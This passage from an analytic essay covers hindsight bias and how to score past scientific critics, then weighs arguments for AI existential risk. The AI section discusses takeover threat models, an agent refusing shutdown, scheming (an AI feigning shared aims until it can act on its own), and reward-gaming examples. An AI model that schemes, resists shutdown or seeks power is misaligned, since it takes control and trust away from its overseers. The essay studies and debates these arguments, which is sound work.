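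Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart operation case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The doctor's decision scored 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death, a bigger gap than in the original. Unlike the eight American students, most of these participants thought that outcomes should count, so some of the gap may come from people consistently applying a different idea of what a good decision is. But among the 44 participants who said that outcomes should not count, ratings were also higher after a success (1.71) than after a death (0.96).

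Baron and Hershey point out that a bad result is some evidence of a bad decision when we don't know what the decision-maker knew. Suppose that half of all critics are careful, and that 5% of the claims they give a credence of 0.05 turn out to be true. The other half are careless, and for them the figure is 20%. If all we know about a critic is that he gave 0.05 to something true, the odds that he is careless are 4 to 1. This is a good reason to read what he wrote. Once we have read it and can see what he knew and how he argued, the outcome adds very little. Stas and Jeffreys published their reasoning, so we should judge that.

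### Knowing how it ended

Reading a dismissal fairly is hard because we know how the story ended. Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of a 1975 paper, tested how much knowing the outcome changes people's judgments. He gave students a passage of about 150 words on the war of 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. One group then estimated the probability of four possible results. Each of the other groups made the same estimates after reading an extra sentence stating that one of the four had happened. The students who did not know the result gave the British a 34% chance of winning. Those who read that the British had won gave them 57%.

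Fischhoff tried this with four events, and some groups read a false ending. In all 24 comparisons, the students thought an outcome more likely if they believed it had happened. The average increase was about 11 percentage points, which roughly doubled the odds. The ending also changed which facts they thought important. According to one sentence in the passage, British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students who believed the British had won rated the relevance of this sentence at 5.8 out of 7, and those who believed the Gurkas had won rated it at 4.1.

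Fischhoff then told 80 other students the ending and asked them to answer as they would have done without it. Their estimates were still about 9 points too high. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed the answers of students who had not known the ending, and were off by nearly as much. Anyone who asks how likely drift should have looked to a geologist in 1926 faces the same task. Because we know about the magnetic stripes on the ocean floor, the ancient ice sheets stand out in Wegener's book and the Greenland longitudes look like a detail.

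A crude correction is to halve the odds. If you feel that a sensible geologist in 1926 would have given drift an even chance, a better guess is about one in three. The effect was larger for outcomes that had seemed unlikely beforehand, so even one in three may be too high for drift.

These results are in some doubt. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a catalogue of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate the paper, two of which failed, in 2024 and 2025. The successful attempt, *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), repeated the second experiment with 890 participants and found a moderate effect. Psychologists have studied hindsight in hundreds of other papers, on subjects from medical diagnosis to labour disputes, so the size of the bias is probably in more doubt than its existence.

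*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) treats hindsight bias as a form of overconfidence, in which people underestimate how much they have to learn. A reader who concludes that Wegener's critics were obviously wrong will expect to recognise the next Wegener easily.

### Believing a claim and working on it

The investigation mark is about pursuing a claim, which doesn't require accepting it. The philosopher Larry Laudan explained in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) why scientists need to pursue theories they don't accept. A new theory has almost always explained less than the established one, because nobody has worked on it for long. If scientists pursued only what they accepted, no new theory would catch up. Laudan thought it reasonable to pursue a line of research that is solving problems faster than its rivals, even if its total record is still worse.

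Whether an investigation is worthwhile depends on more than the probability that the claim is true. If p is that probability, V is what we gain by finding that the claim is true, W is what we gain by finding that it is false, and C is the cost, the investigation pays when

pV + (1 − p)W > C

Suppose that p is 0.05, V is 100 and C is 12. If a negative result is worthless (W is 0), the expected gain is 5, which is less than the cost, and we should spend the money on something else. If W is 10, the expected gain is 14.5 and we should go ahead. The decision in this example depends on W, though people tend to argue about p.

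Press and Thorne (1972) made essentially this argument about Weber in *Gravitational-Wave Astronomy*. Writing before the main searches by other groups had reported, they said the future of the field looked bright whether or not he was detecting waves. If he was, physicists would spend the next decade measuring the waves and working out their source. If he wasn't, the cause of his signals might be astronomically interesting, and he would at least have helped develop the technology for detecting waves from sources physicists understood. They had good reason to expect such waves, since every theory of gravity that still agreed with experiment predicted them.

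They did less well on two of the other marks. They called Weber's evidence "fairly convincing", though they admitted that nobody had a plausible explanation of the source. They also expected the technology to be able to detect waves from well-understood sources by 1980, which was 35 years too early. Their own estimates might have made them more cautious, because the strongest known double stars produced strains of only 10⁻²² to 10⁻²¹ at the Earth, in waves that took hours to complete a cycle.

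But they handled their uncertainty well. They put everything that depended on Weber's observations into the last section of the review, so that a disproof would not make the rest irrelevant. A reader in 1975 who no longer believed Weber could still use the other sections. They also published guesses about other sources that they expected to be wrong "in many, if not most respects", because experimenters needed something to plan against.

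In *Rationality and irrationality in the history of continental drift* (2012), the philosophers Dunja Šešelja and Erik Weber (not the physicist) asked whether drift deserved the same treatment in the 1920s. They judged Wegener's theory by standards meant for young theories, such as whether it explained important things and offered a programme for dealing with its problems. They concluded that it was worth pursuing, and that it was irrational for geologists to reject it as unworthy of pursuit. Those geologists may still have been right not to accept it yet.

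Their view has considerable merit. Some useful tests were cheap. Du Toit's journey to South America cost the Carnegie Institution little compared with what it might have shown, and a careful comparison of the rocks on both sides of the Atlantic would have been useful even if the continents had never moved. The Danish longitude measurements on Greenland were also worth funding, although they found nothing. Even Lake, who accused Wegener of advocating a cause, wrote in the same review that he "presents an interesting case", according to the extracts in INCOIS's *Criticism of Wegener's continental drift*.

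But each geologist had only one career. The evidence that eventually settled the question came from instruments and ocean surveys that did not exist in 1926, and a young researcher could easily have spent thirty years on drift without a decisive result. So I would not mark anyone down for choosing to work on something else, since a field needs only some of its members to pursue an unlikely idea. The complaint is much stronger against those who discouraged others, such as the lecturer who sneered at Attenborough for asking about drift. Fano and Macchia, in *Robustness and The Rejection of Wegener’s Continental Drift in the Thirties*, write that even in the middle of the century only a few scientists thought it a working hypothesis worth their attention, which is surely too few.

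Historians and philosophers still disagree about how rational the debate over continental drift was. Weber and Šešelja replied in 2020 to Pellegrini, who doubts that evidence alone changes minds. According to Pellegrini, they say his criticism may apply to "crude empiricism" but not to more careful accounts of scientific rationality. A Dutch article, *Alfred Wegeners theorie van continentendrift en haar rivalen* (2021), treats the early debate as a rational disagreement that later became a rational consensus. That is possible if the two sides started from different odds, but different starting odds do not excuse either side for refusing to look at more evidence.

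### Changing one's mind

A critic's starting credence matters less if he is willing to revise it. Suppose a geologist in 1926 thought that drift had one chance in a thousand. Suppose also that the magnetism of old rocks was a hundred times more probable if the continents had moved than if they hadn't, and the stripes on the ocean floor a thousand times more probable. His odds should then have gone from 999 to 1 against to about 100 to 1 in favour. He could have been extremely sceptical for thirty years and still reached the right conclusion. But if he had started at exactly zero, no evidence could have changed his mind, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is zero.

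Jeffreys knew this. His *Theory of Probability* (1939) is a founding work of modern Bayesian statistics, and he argued that no amount of evidence could support a scientific law that started with zero probability. He lived for more than twenty years after the evidence from the ocean floor came in and never accepted drift. Either his starting odds were worse than one in a hundred thousand, or he thought the new evidence was far weaker than almost all of his colleagues did.

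We can often decide this mark before any new evidence arrives by checking whether the critic said what would change his mind. Marignac did when he asked for atomic weights from unrelated compounds. Drever did something similar at Tel Aviv when he listed the kinds of signal his own detector could have missed.

### Marks for the critics

Here are marks for the main critics of Prout, Weber and Wegener:

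| Critic | Credence | Evidence | Investigation | Reopening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stas, 1860 | Excellent on exact multiples, poor on a common cause | Excellent on the weights, but they could not show that the elements were distinct entities | Excellent. He spent years testing the claim | Mixed. He gave up a belief he had held, then called it a "pure illusion" and closed the subject |
| Marignac, 1860 | Good on both claims | Good, though too sure that the near-whole numbers could not be chance | Good. He proposed a further test | Excellent |
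| Weber's replicators, about 1975 | Excellent. They doubted his signals, and most already believed that the waves exist | Very good. They tried his method on their own data | Excellent. They built detectors | Very good. One search ran for 440 days after most physicists had made up their minds |
| Jeffreys, 1920s to 1989 | Excellent on Wegener's forces, very poor on moving continents | Sound on the forces, far too confident that the crust was rigid | Fair. He examined the physics himself, but treated the matter as settled | Very poor |
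| Longwell, 1926 | No mark. His statements point in different directions | Fair | Good. He asked for "respectful and sympathetic interest" | Good at that date |
| Longwell, 1969 | Good. He no longer disputed the conclusion | Poor on the early supporters, whose reasons were better than he said | No mark. Others had done the work | Fair. He came round, but late |

Adding up each row would be a mistake, because a high total could hide the one error. Stas and Jeffreys each had a sound result but drew a conclusion it did not support. Stas's measurements were still enormously valuable to chemists, and a single grade would not show that.

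The credence marks also can't be compared across rows. A forecaster in the Sahara who predicts a 1% chance of rain every day will have a much better Brier score than a forecaster in Glasgow, regardless of skill. Weber's replicators had a similarly easy prediction to make because established theory already supported them, while Jeffreys and Longwell had no such reliable guide.

Longwell needs two rows because his views changed. In 1926, according to Oreskes, he said that the displacement hypothesis "in its general form" promised to solve some troublesome enigmas. That careful wording separates the idea that continents move from Wegener's version of how they do. The 1969 textbook doesn't make this distinction when it says that the early supporters relied mostly on the wrong reasons. Someone who knew only the later remark would think much less of him.

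The same scoring works for dissenters. Weber would score excellent on investigation, poor on evidence and very poor on reopening.

### Reading credences from old texts

One objection is that nobody in 1860 wrote down a probability. Stas may have called Prout's law an illusion because he was 99% sure it was false, or he may have been less sure and written out of annoyance.

We can handle some of this with ranges. Suppose Stas's credence was at most 0.05 for exact multiples and at most 0.2 for a common cause. His total penalty is then between 0.64 and 1. Suppose Marignac's was at most 0.2 for exact multiples and between 0.5 and 0.95 for a common cause, which he thought the data all but proved. His total is then below 0.3, so he scores better than Stas whichever figures we choose from these ranges. Longwell's private enthusiasm and lukewarm review in 1926 are consistent with a credence in moving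 continents anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6, which gives a penalty from 0.81 down to 0.16. That range is too wide to show whether he was a good judge, so it is better to leave his score blank.

People may also write more firmly than they believe. If so, we are scoring their published words rather than their beliefs, but that is reasonable, because other scientists could act only on the published words.

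A second difficulty is that we can never check a credence in a single event. Fischhoff gives the example of somebody who says there was a 7% chance of thermonuclear war during the 1960s. There was no war, but that rules out only an estimate of 100%. Similarly, the truth about isotopes does not prove that Stas's credence of 0.01 was unreasonable. It shows only that he was a long way from the truth, which is all the credence mark is supposed to measure.

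When we give the credence mark, we have to judge the past by the present, because we can't score a belief without using our best information about what is true. That information may change. A historian who marked Longwell in 1950 would probably have praised his doubts.

We can reduce the unfairness by comparing a critic with people who had the same evidence and also did not know the outcome. Two such people are Marignac, who read Stas's own numbers in 1860 and reached a different conclusion without knowing about isotopes, and Holmes, who in the late 1920s knew about the same weak forces as Jeffreys and looked for a stronger one. But we have heard of their opinions partly because they turned out well, so using them as the standard lets the outcome affect the score again. The average well-informed contemporary is a fairer comparison. By that standard, Stas was typical of Continental chemists,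 and Jeffreys in 1930 was typical of geophysicists. Jeffreys did not fall far out of line with people who had read the same papers until after about 1967.

### Critics who never looked

Some people who dismissed Wegener had read him closely, and others had only heard that he was wrong. It seems unfair to give both the same marks, so this scheme gives no mark for assessing the evidence to anyone who never examined it, even if their conclusion was right.

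Someone who dismisses a claim without examining it can still have a sensible credence. Nobody has time to examine every strange claim, and if one in ten claims of some kind is true, 0.1 is a good credence for somebody who knows nothing more. His average penalty will be 0.09. Now suppose a more diligent critic tests each claim, and true claims pass her test 90% of the time and false ones 10% of the time. She should give 0.5 to a claim that passes and about 0.012 to one that fails. Her average penalty is about 0.055, so her extra work improves her score over many claims, though it may not on any one claim. If a false claim passes her test, her penalty is 0.25, while the man who didn't examine it gets 0.01.

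Critics who have not studied a claim themselves also should not count as additional evidence against it. If there is an 80% chance that Jeffreys's argument about the rigid crust is sound, and a hundred geologists reject drift because he did, the chance is still 80%. A geologist would have deserved a good score for saying in 1930 that he had not studied drift, that theories like it were usually wrong, and that he was glad somebody was checking.

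## Do the conclusions of AI risk arguments outrun their premises?

How well a critic did depends on which claim he rejected, and people who warn about AI make claims of very different strength. Some say that AI might cause a catastrophe this century. Others say that the first superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any human at almost every mental task, will kill everyone. An argument can adequately support the first claim without coming close to supporting the second.

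A conclusion can outrun its premises in confidence, as when the premises make it plausible but its advocate calls it nearly certain. Marignac did this when he ruled out coincidence as an explanation of the near-whole atomic weights. A conclusion can also be broader than its premises support. Stas's weighings refuted the claim that atomic weights are exact multiples of hydrogen's, but he also concluded that the elements were distinct entities. Or advocates can keep a conclusion while replacing the grounds for it, as Weber did when he adopted a new quantum theory of his bar detectors and continued to report gravitational waves.

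Arguments about AI need particular care over scope, because "the end of humanity" can mean several things. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates human extinction, the collapse of civilisation and the loss of human influence over the future. An AI might wreck the world economy without ending civilisation, and many people might survive if civilisation did collapse. People might also survive with no say in anything important. Evidence that AI could cause a collapse is therefore much weaker evidence that it would kill everybody.

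### The classic argument

The American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was then at Oxford, gave the argument its classic form. The AI researcher Richard Ngo restated it in *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* (2019). It has four main premises:

1. People will build AI systems that exceed human abilities, and these systems will then improve very quickly, by redesigning themselves or by running on more hardware.
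2. Their goals will differ from ours, because nobody can write down exactly what humans value.
3. Whatever its goals, an AI will find power useful for achieving them.
4. An AI that seeks power against our wishes will get it, because we will have no chance to notice the problem and correct it.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom concluded that "the default outcome of the creation of machine superintelligence is existential catastrophe". An existential catastrophe destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not it kills everybody. "Default" allows that people might prevent it, but the claim is still strong.

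The premise about goals is easy to overstate. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any goal. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, illustrates it with a program that tries to lose at chess. Making the program more intelligent will not lead it to see that it ought to win. But the thesis concerns what is possible, and Carlsmith notes that intelligent systems could still tend towards some goals in practice. The thesis removes one reason to expect a superintelligence to be kind, but it doesn't establish how likely an unkind one is.

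The fourth premise relies heavily on the first. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Adamczewski argues that the case in Bostrom's book depends on a sudden jump in AI ability. If AI improves gradually, weaker systems would probably try to deceive people and get caught, so engineers could learn by trial and error. Rival systems of similar strength would also make it hard for any one system to take over.

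### Six premises and five per cent

Carlsmith's version does not depend on a sudden jump. It concerns systems that beat the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or persuasion, and that make plans and understand what power would do for them. He gave each premise a credence on the assumption that all the earlier ones were true:

| Premise, for the period up to 2070 | Credence | Running product |
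|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Building ones that would not seek power in unintended ways is much harder than building ones that would but still look attractive to use | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Some of them seek power in ways that cause over $1 trillion of damage | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
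| That is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Multiplying the probabilities Carlsmith gave his six premises yields about 5%. He thought he should add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six. In May 2022 he raised his estimate to more than 10%. Raising both of the 0.4 probabilities to 0.56 would be enough to do that.

His reasons for doubt matter as much as the numbers. He thought that training systems against visible power-seeking might do much to solve the problem, and that a system would hide its intentions only if it had a fairly specific set of incentives. He also expected smaller accidents to serve as warnings. And a trillion dollars of damage is only about six times the damage from Hurricane Katrina, so a disaster of that size could still fall far short of ending human control.

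Multiplying credences can give a result that is too high or too low. Suppose three premises each have an even chance of being true. If they are independent, the chance that all three are true is 0.125. But if all three are true when nobody can control advanced AI, and all three are false when somebody can, the chance is 0.5. Carlsmith allows for this by having each credence assume the earlier premises, but he admits that it is hard to fully imagine that they are true. People are also reluctant to give any premise a very high credence, so long arguments tend to produce low numbers. Ten premises at 0.9 each give only 0.35. Yudkowsky calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. Carlsmith replies that some conclusions do need many things to be true, and that condensing an argument into one or two premises hides this.

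The probability of the conclusion is the product of the credences in the premises, so the conclusion does not outrun them in confidence. The uncertainty is in the credences, which Carlsmith calls unstable and subjective. Changing both of the 0.4s to 0.1 lowers the result to 0.3%, and changing them to 0.8 raises it to 21%.

The length of time an estimate covers also matters. A constant risk of 0.1% a year adds up to about 5% over fifty years and 63% over a thousand. *AI Survival Stories* considers failures to control AI over thousands of years, so its estimate could be far higher than Carlsmith's even if both assumed the same risk in any one decade.

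### Near-certainty

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares are much more confident in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile reply, they argue that future AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from ours. Once these AIs are more powerful than humans, the argument goes, they will kill everybody as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

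*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks one reading of the book into four claims that must all be true, the first being that current techniques can reach superintelligence. If near-certainty means 95%, a reader must be about 98.7% confident in each claim, on average, given the ones before it.

Carlsmith's 5% isn't directly comparable with this, because it allows for the chance that nobody can or wants to build dangerous systems by 2070. If we assume that people can build them and have strong reasons to, his other four credences multiply to about 10%. He could consistently think a superintelligence more dangerous than that, because his systems need only beat humans at some tasks and he distinguishes "better than human" from "arbitrarily capable". Even so, a reader who starts at 10% needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about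 170 to reach 95%.

Yudkowsky and Soares's main evidence is an analogy with evolution. In the version given by Ngo, who credits Soares with explaining the problem to him, evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, but humans want many other things. Training likewise selects AI systems for performance, so they too may end up wanting something else. The analogy is good evidence that selection can produce goals that differ from what it selects for. It is much weaker evidence that those goals will be fatal to us every time, because it is a single case and because people who train AI, unlike evolution, can deliberately choose the examples, test the results and try again.

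A defender can reply that testing helps only while the system is too weak to resist or to fool the tests. This worry is reasonable, and if correct it would make several of the four claims true together, which is the best way to support a high estimate of the risk. But it is a claim about how superintelligent systems will behave in tests, and nobody has observed such a system.

*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares neither state their premises clearly nor offer a theory that data could refute. These faults don't make their conclusion false, since nobody could check Holmes's mantle currents in 1931 either, but they are a good reason not to be 95% sure of it. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) objects that the theses in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are speculative and neglect current technical constraints. This objection is less persuasive, because the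 book is about future systems, which may not have the same constraints.

### Does almost every goal lead to power?

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things, such as survival and resources, would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help with most goals from the claim that most agents would pursue it. The argument for catastrophe needs the still stronger claim that most agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

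Alexander Turner and his colleagues tried to support the thesis mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). They model an agent that moves between states of the world and gets a reward in each, and they define power, roughly, as the ability to achieve many different goals. They prove that keeping more options open gives an agent at least as much power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among the states.

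Suppose an agent can either shut down, which is one state, or enter a room and settle in any of nine other states. The ten states have different rewards, assigned at random, and the agent cares only about the reward of the state it ends up in. Shutting down has the highest reward one time in ten, so the agent will refuse to shut down nine times in ten.

One of Thorstad's three objections is that resisting shutdown is a long way from taking over the world. Turner's group only conjectured that agents would also gather resources at the expense of others.

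He also thinks the result is too easy to reverse. Suppose we add a place called Dreamland, which the agent can never leave and which contains ninety states, each a harmless way of counting sheep. The highest reward is now in Dreamland 90 times out of 100, so by the same reasoning most AIs would go there and count sheep for ever. If that is right, the danger is easy to avoid. But if a sensible agent would see that ninety ways of counting sheep are much the same, the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour.

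Thorstad's other objection is that agents don't get their goals by having values shuffled among outcomes. He values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, many more arrangements of his values would lead him to act wickedly, but he is no more likely to have one of those arrangements.

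Turner had already qualified some of his claims. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* he called one of the relationships he had shown "a bit tautological", though he still thought there was a good chance that a fully general theorem existed.

The best reply to Thorstad comes from the philosopher Christian Tarsney in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025). Tarsney thinks there is important truth in the idea that power is useful for most goals, and he defends it formally. He also proves that it can't rank all of an agent's options, so we often can't predict an agent's choice from which option brings more power. But he argues that the idea predicts behaviour better when an agent has a chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent that turns down control of everything gives up far more than a person who turns down a promotion, because such control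 is the surest way to get almost anything it wants. The thesis is therefore most useful in the cases that worry Yudkowsky, and fairly weak for an AI that has to coexist with many others.

Gallow reached a more sceptical result in *Instrumental Divergence* by asking what rational agents would do if their desires were random. He found a bias towards choices that leave less to chance and, as Bostrom expected, a bias towards keeping their desires unchanged. According to Thorstad, Gallow also found that agents may tend to keep their options open, but pointed out that disempowering humans might remove some options by leaving fewer agents to deal with. He thinks that showing AIs will seek power in a dangerous way requires assuming more about what they want.

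Philosophers disagree even about the bias towards keeping one's desires. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. An AI that switches from wanting paperclips to wanting stamps is not neglecting the means to a goal it has, because it no longer has the paperclip goal. One commenter in an online discussion of the paper replies that people will probably build AIs that judge the future by their present goals anyway, since humans roughly do the same. This seems right, but it makes the danger depend on what people build, whereas the instrumental convergence thesis was supposed to apply to almost any agent.

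*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* asks what it means for an action to "promote" a goal and argues that existing accounts of promotion can't support Bostrom's argument. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) finds that the argument from instrumental convergence needs substantial extra assumptions to show that AIs will be catastrophically hard to switch off.

An AI that wants power still has to get it. Nations have conflicting goals, but they often keep the peace because each can hurt the others. *AI Survival Stories* replies that deterrence requires somewhat comparable power, which humans may not have with a superintelligence. This reply is good for superintelligence but much weaker for systems that are only somewhat better than us at some things.

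### How wrong must the goals be?

It would not be surprising if every AI had slightly wrong goals. Thorstad's example is a system that cares a little too much about whether people drink green tea. But a catastrophe requires a system that cares far too little about human disempowerment, or wants something else so much that it outweighs that concern.

Critics and defenders mostly accept the same small examples. Researchers rewarded an agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had to open chests with keys, learned to value the keys. When keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand far more. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined a superintelligence giving everybody tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible. Thorstad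 told the language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer that aimed to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

The answer is good evidence that the model understands what people object to, and it removes an old worry that an AI would be too literal-minded to know what we meant. But it is much weaker evidence about what a system would do with real power, since a system like Carlsmith's chess program could learn everything humans mean by "good" and still try to lose.

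Some defenders expect AIs to have badly wrong goals because there are so many such goals to have. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the reasoning. Only a tiny fraction of the goals a superintelligence could have are compatible with our survival, so unless we have a good reason to expect otherwise, it will probably have one that isn't. Carlsmith has discussed a similar argument about scheming, which is when an AI pretends to share our aims until it can safely pursue its own. A schemer can have almost any goal, as long as it sees that behaving well for now serves that goal, while an AI that isn't scheming must have a harmless one.

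Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope criticize this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* by applying it to ordinary neural networks, the kind of program behind today's AI. Far more possible networks fit the training examples and fail on new ones than succeed on both, so counting possible networks would lead us to expect trained networks to usually fail on new examples. They usually don't, because training does not choose among the possible networks at random.

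We can learn very little about the chance of a schemer by counting goals unless we also know how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose that 1,000 goals fit an AI's behaviour in training, and that 10 are harmless and 990 would make it a schemer. If training is equally likely to produce each goal, the chance of a schemer is 99%. If it is a thousand times more likely to produce any particular harmless goal than any particular scheming one, the chance falls to about 9%.

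Strutt also assumed that all the possibilities were equally likely when he tested Prout's whole numbers, but he then compared the result with measured atomic weights. A counting argument draws its conclusion from the assumption without comparing the result with measurements.

Defenders can still make a more modest reply. Engineers now know how to train networks that cope with new examples, but they had to learn how, and it was not foolish to worry about the problem beforehand. Nobody yet knows whether the same methods prevent scheming. Belrose and Pope are right that counting gives no good estimate of the probability of scheming, but their title goes further. Because many goals fit the same behaviour, good behaviour in training does not prove that an AI has good goals, and the agent with the keys is a real example of this.

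### Runaway improvement

The sudden jump in the classic argument comes from self-improvement. An AI that can design a better AI produces a successor that is even better at designing AI, and so on. According to the singularity hypothesis, this process will quickly make machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad (2024) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that its defenders, including Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers, have not adequately supported its assumptions about growth.

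An argument that a machine can improve itself doesn't establish how far it will get, unless we know how quickly the improvements become harder to find. Suppose we could measure intelligence on a simple scale, and a machine improved itself in every round. If each round adds 10%, a hundred rounds multiply the starting level by nearly 14,000. If the first round adds 10%, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, the total never gets more than about 21% above the start.

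*The Problem*, which sets out the case for alarm, gives another argument that machines could far surpass us. AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go, started with no knowledge of the game and within three days played far better than any human, without studying human games. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. These facts are good evidence that human ability is not a natural limit. They are weaker evidence about how fast AI could advance in other fields, because a program can play itself at Go millions of times inside a computer, while a new drug or a chip factory needs physical work that takes time. Carlsmith makes a similar point about laboratories and computer chips.

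The classic argument would be much weaker without a singularity, since Bostrom needed a sudden jump to explain why we couldn't correct our mistakes. Carlsmith's argument would be affected much less, because he thinks companies and governments might go on using unsafe systems even as the accidents get worse, since the careful ones would fall behind their competitors.

### A normal technology?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world enormously without becoming independent agents. They present "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat it.

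Much of their case concerns the delay between the invention of a technology and its wide use. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan separates the invention of a method from the products that use it, their first users and the slow adaptation of everybody else. He sees a large gap between AI models and useful products, and argues that testing a model doesn't tell us whether a product will be useful. If powerful AI spreads slowly, people have more time to notice and fix its faults, which counts against the fourth premise of the classic argument.

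The delay is real for technologies that depend on people adopting them. A defender of the classic argument can reply that it would not slow the kind of system at issue, an AI that broke into computers or earned money on its own initiative. Even a perfectly accurate description of AI today does not establish Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction. If they relied only on that description, their conclusion would cover more than their premises do, just as Bostrom's does. They also argue from the long history of slow adoption, but that history includes no technology that could make plans.

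The dispute continues. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still called it the fundamental question in May 2026. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply from the same year, suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay has remained popular because people would like it to be true, and the reply's author admits to wanting this too. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right. Narayanan and Kapoor have themselves been suspicious of some of their supporters. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they found it strange that interest in the essay surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people, and asked how reliable people's evidence could be if a single product changed their minds.

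Other reassuring arguments have gaps too. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out several of them premise by premise, as philosophers have done for the alarming ones. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs the reasoning of both optimists and pessimists. Five of its speakers argue that humanity already faces nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and climate change, so AI is more likely to stop us destroying ourselves than to destroy us. Those dangers would give a helpful AI plenty to do, but their existence doesn't show that AI will be helpful.

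### When the reasons change

At a conference in 2019, Ngo counted six arguments for worrying about AI, and thought that a person could accept any one of them without the others. One was the classic argument, and another was a slow version of it in which AI systems gradually take over the economy. The others were that it is difficult to give an AI the goals we intend, that no human can safely hold so much power for so long, that people might misuse AI (to invent weapons, for example), and that anything with such a large impact deserves attention.

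This made him uneasy because, he wrote, a field keeping its conclusions while the reasons for them change is "a warning sign for motivated cognition", meaning that people may be looking for reasons to believe what they already believe. Adamczewski described the change in more detail. Some researchers, such as Paul Christiano and Katja Grace, had dropped the sudden jump but kept the worry about AI goals. Others had moved to misuse, war between great powers or competition that wears away human values. He found that the newer arguments were generally less detailed than Bostrom's, and that the risks unrelated to AI goals were rarely existential in scale.

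Carlsmith answers that the basic idea has been fairly constant, at least for him and many people he knows. The idea is that advanced AI agents would be very powerful and, if their goals were bad, might have reasons to disempower us. He adds that Ngo's views have since changed. Ngo gave the best reply, an analogy he credited to the AI researcher Beth Barnes. Before anybody had built a nuclear weapon, people could have feared that somebody would use one deliberately, that one would go off by accident, that the chain reaction would be much larger than expected, or that the weapons would destabilise politics. People with these different fears would have looked as disorganised as the people at Ngo's conference, but they would have been right to worry.

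New reasons for an old conclusion are only weak evidence of rationalisation. If people who are rationalising would produce new reasons 90% of the time, and people with a sound worry about a complicated subject would do so 60% of the time, then seeing new reasons multiplies the odds of rationalisation by only 1.5. The arguments may also have changed because newcomers rejected the old one and found their own, or because the early writers held several all along and published the one they thought clearest.

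A reader can learn more by checking whether the advocate's credence moved. Someone who based most of his belief on the sudden jump and then gave up that premise should have become noticeably less worried, at least until he found another reason. If his credence never falls, whatever he gives up, his stated reasons are probably not the ones that persuaded him. But the reader has to know how much he relied on the jump. The geologist who based only a fifth of her credence on Wegener's forces was right to change her mind very little when they failed.

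Several arguments for a conclusion support it less if they share a doubtful premise. Suppose three arguments each have a 20% chance of being sound, and any one of them would establish the conclusion. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is sound is 49%. If all three depend entirely on the same doubtful premise, it is still 20%. The classic argument, the argument that it is hard to give an AI the right goals, and the argument that AI will slowly take over the economy all assume that AI systems will have goals we don't share. Solving that problem would defeat all three. Misuse doesn't depend on this assumption, since it needs only a human with bad intentions and an AI that obeys him.

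But separate arguments may support different conclusions. If misuse could kill millions of people but not everybody, it supports a weaker conclusion than Bostrom's, and anyone who moves from one to the other without saying so is doing what Prout's defenders did when they halved the unit. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, disagrees that risks other than rogue AI are smaller. He thinks the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give people, including easier ways to make dangerous technologies, and that many who find a rogue AI implausible have wrongly dismissed existential risk altogether. The engineer at the well would have made the same mistake if he had ruled out the tannery and then assumed the water was safe to drink.

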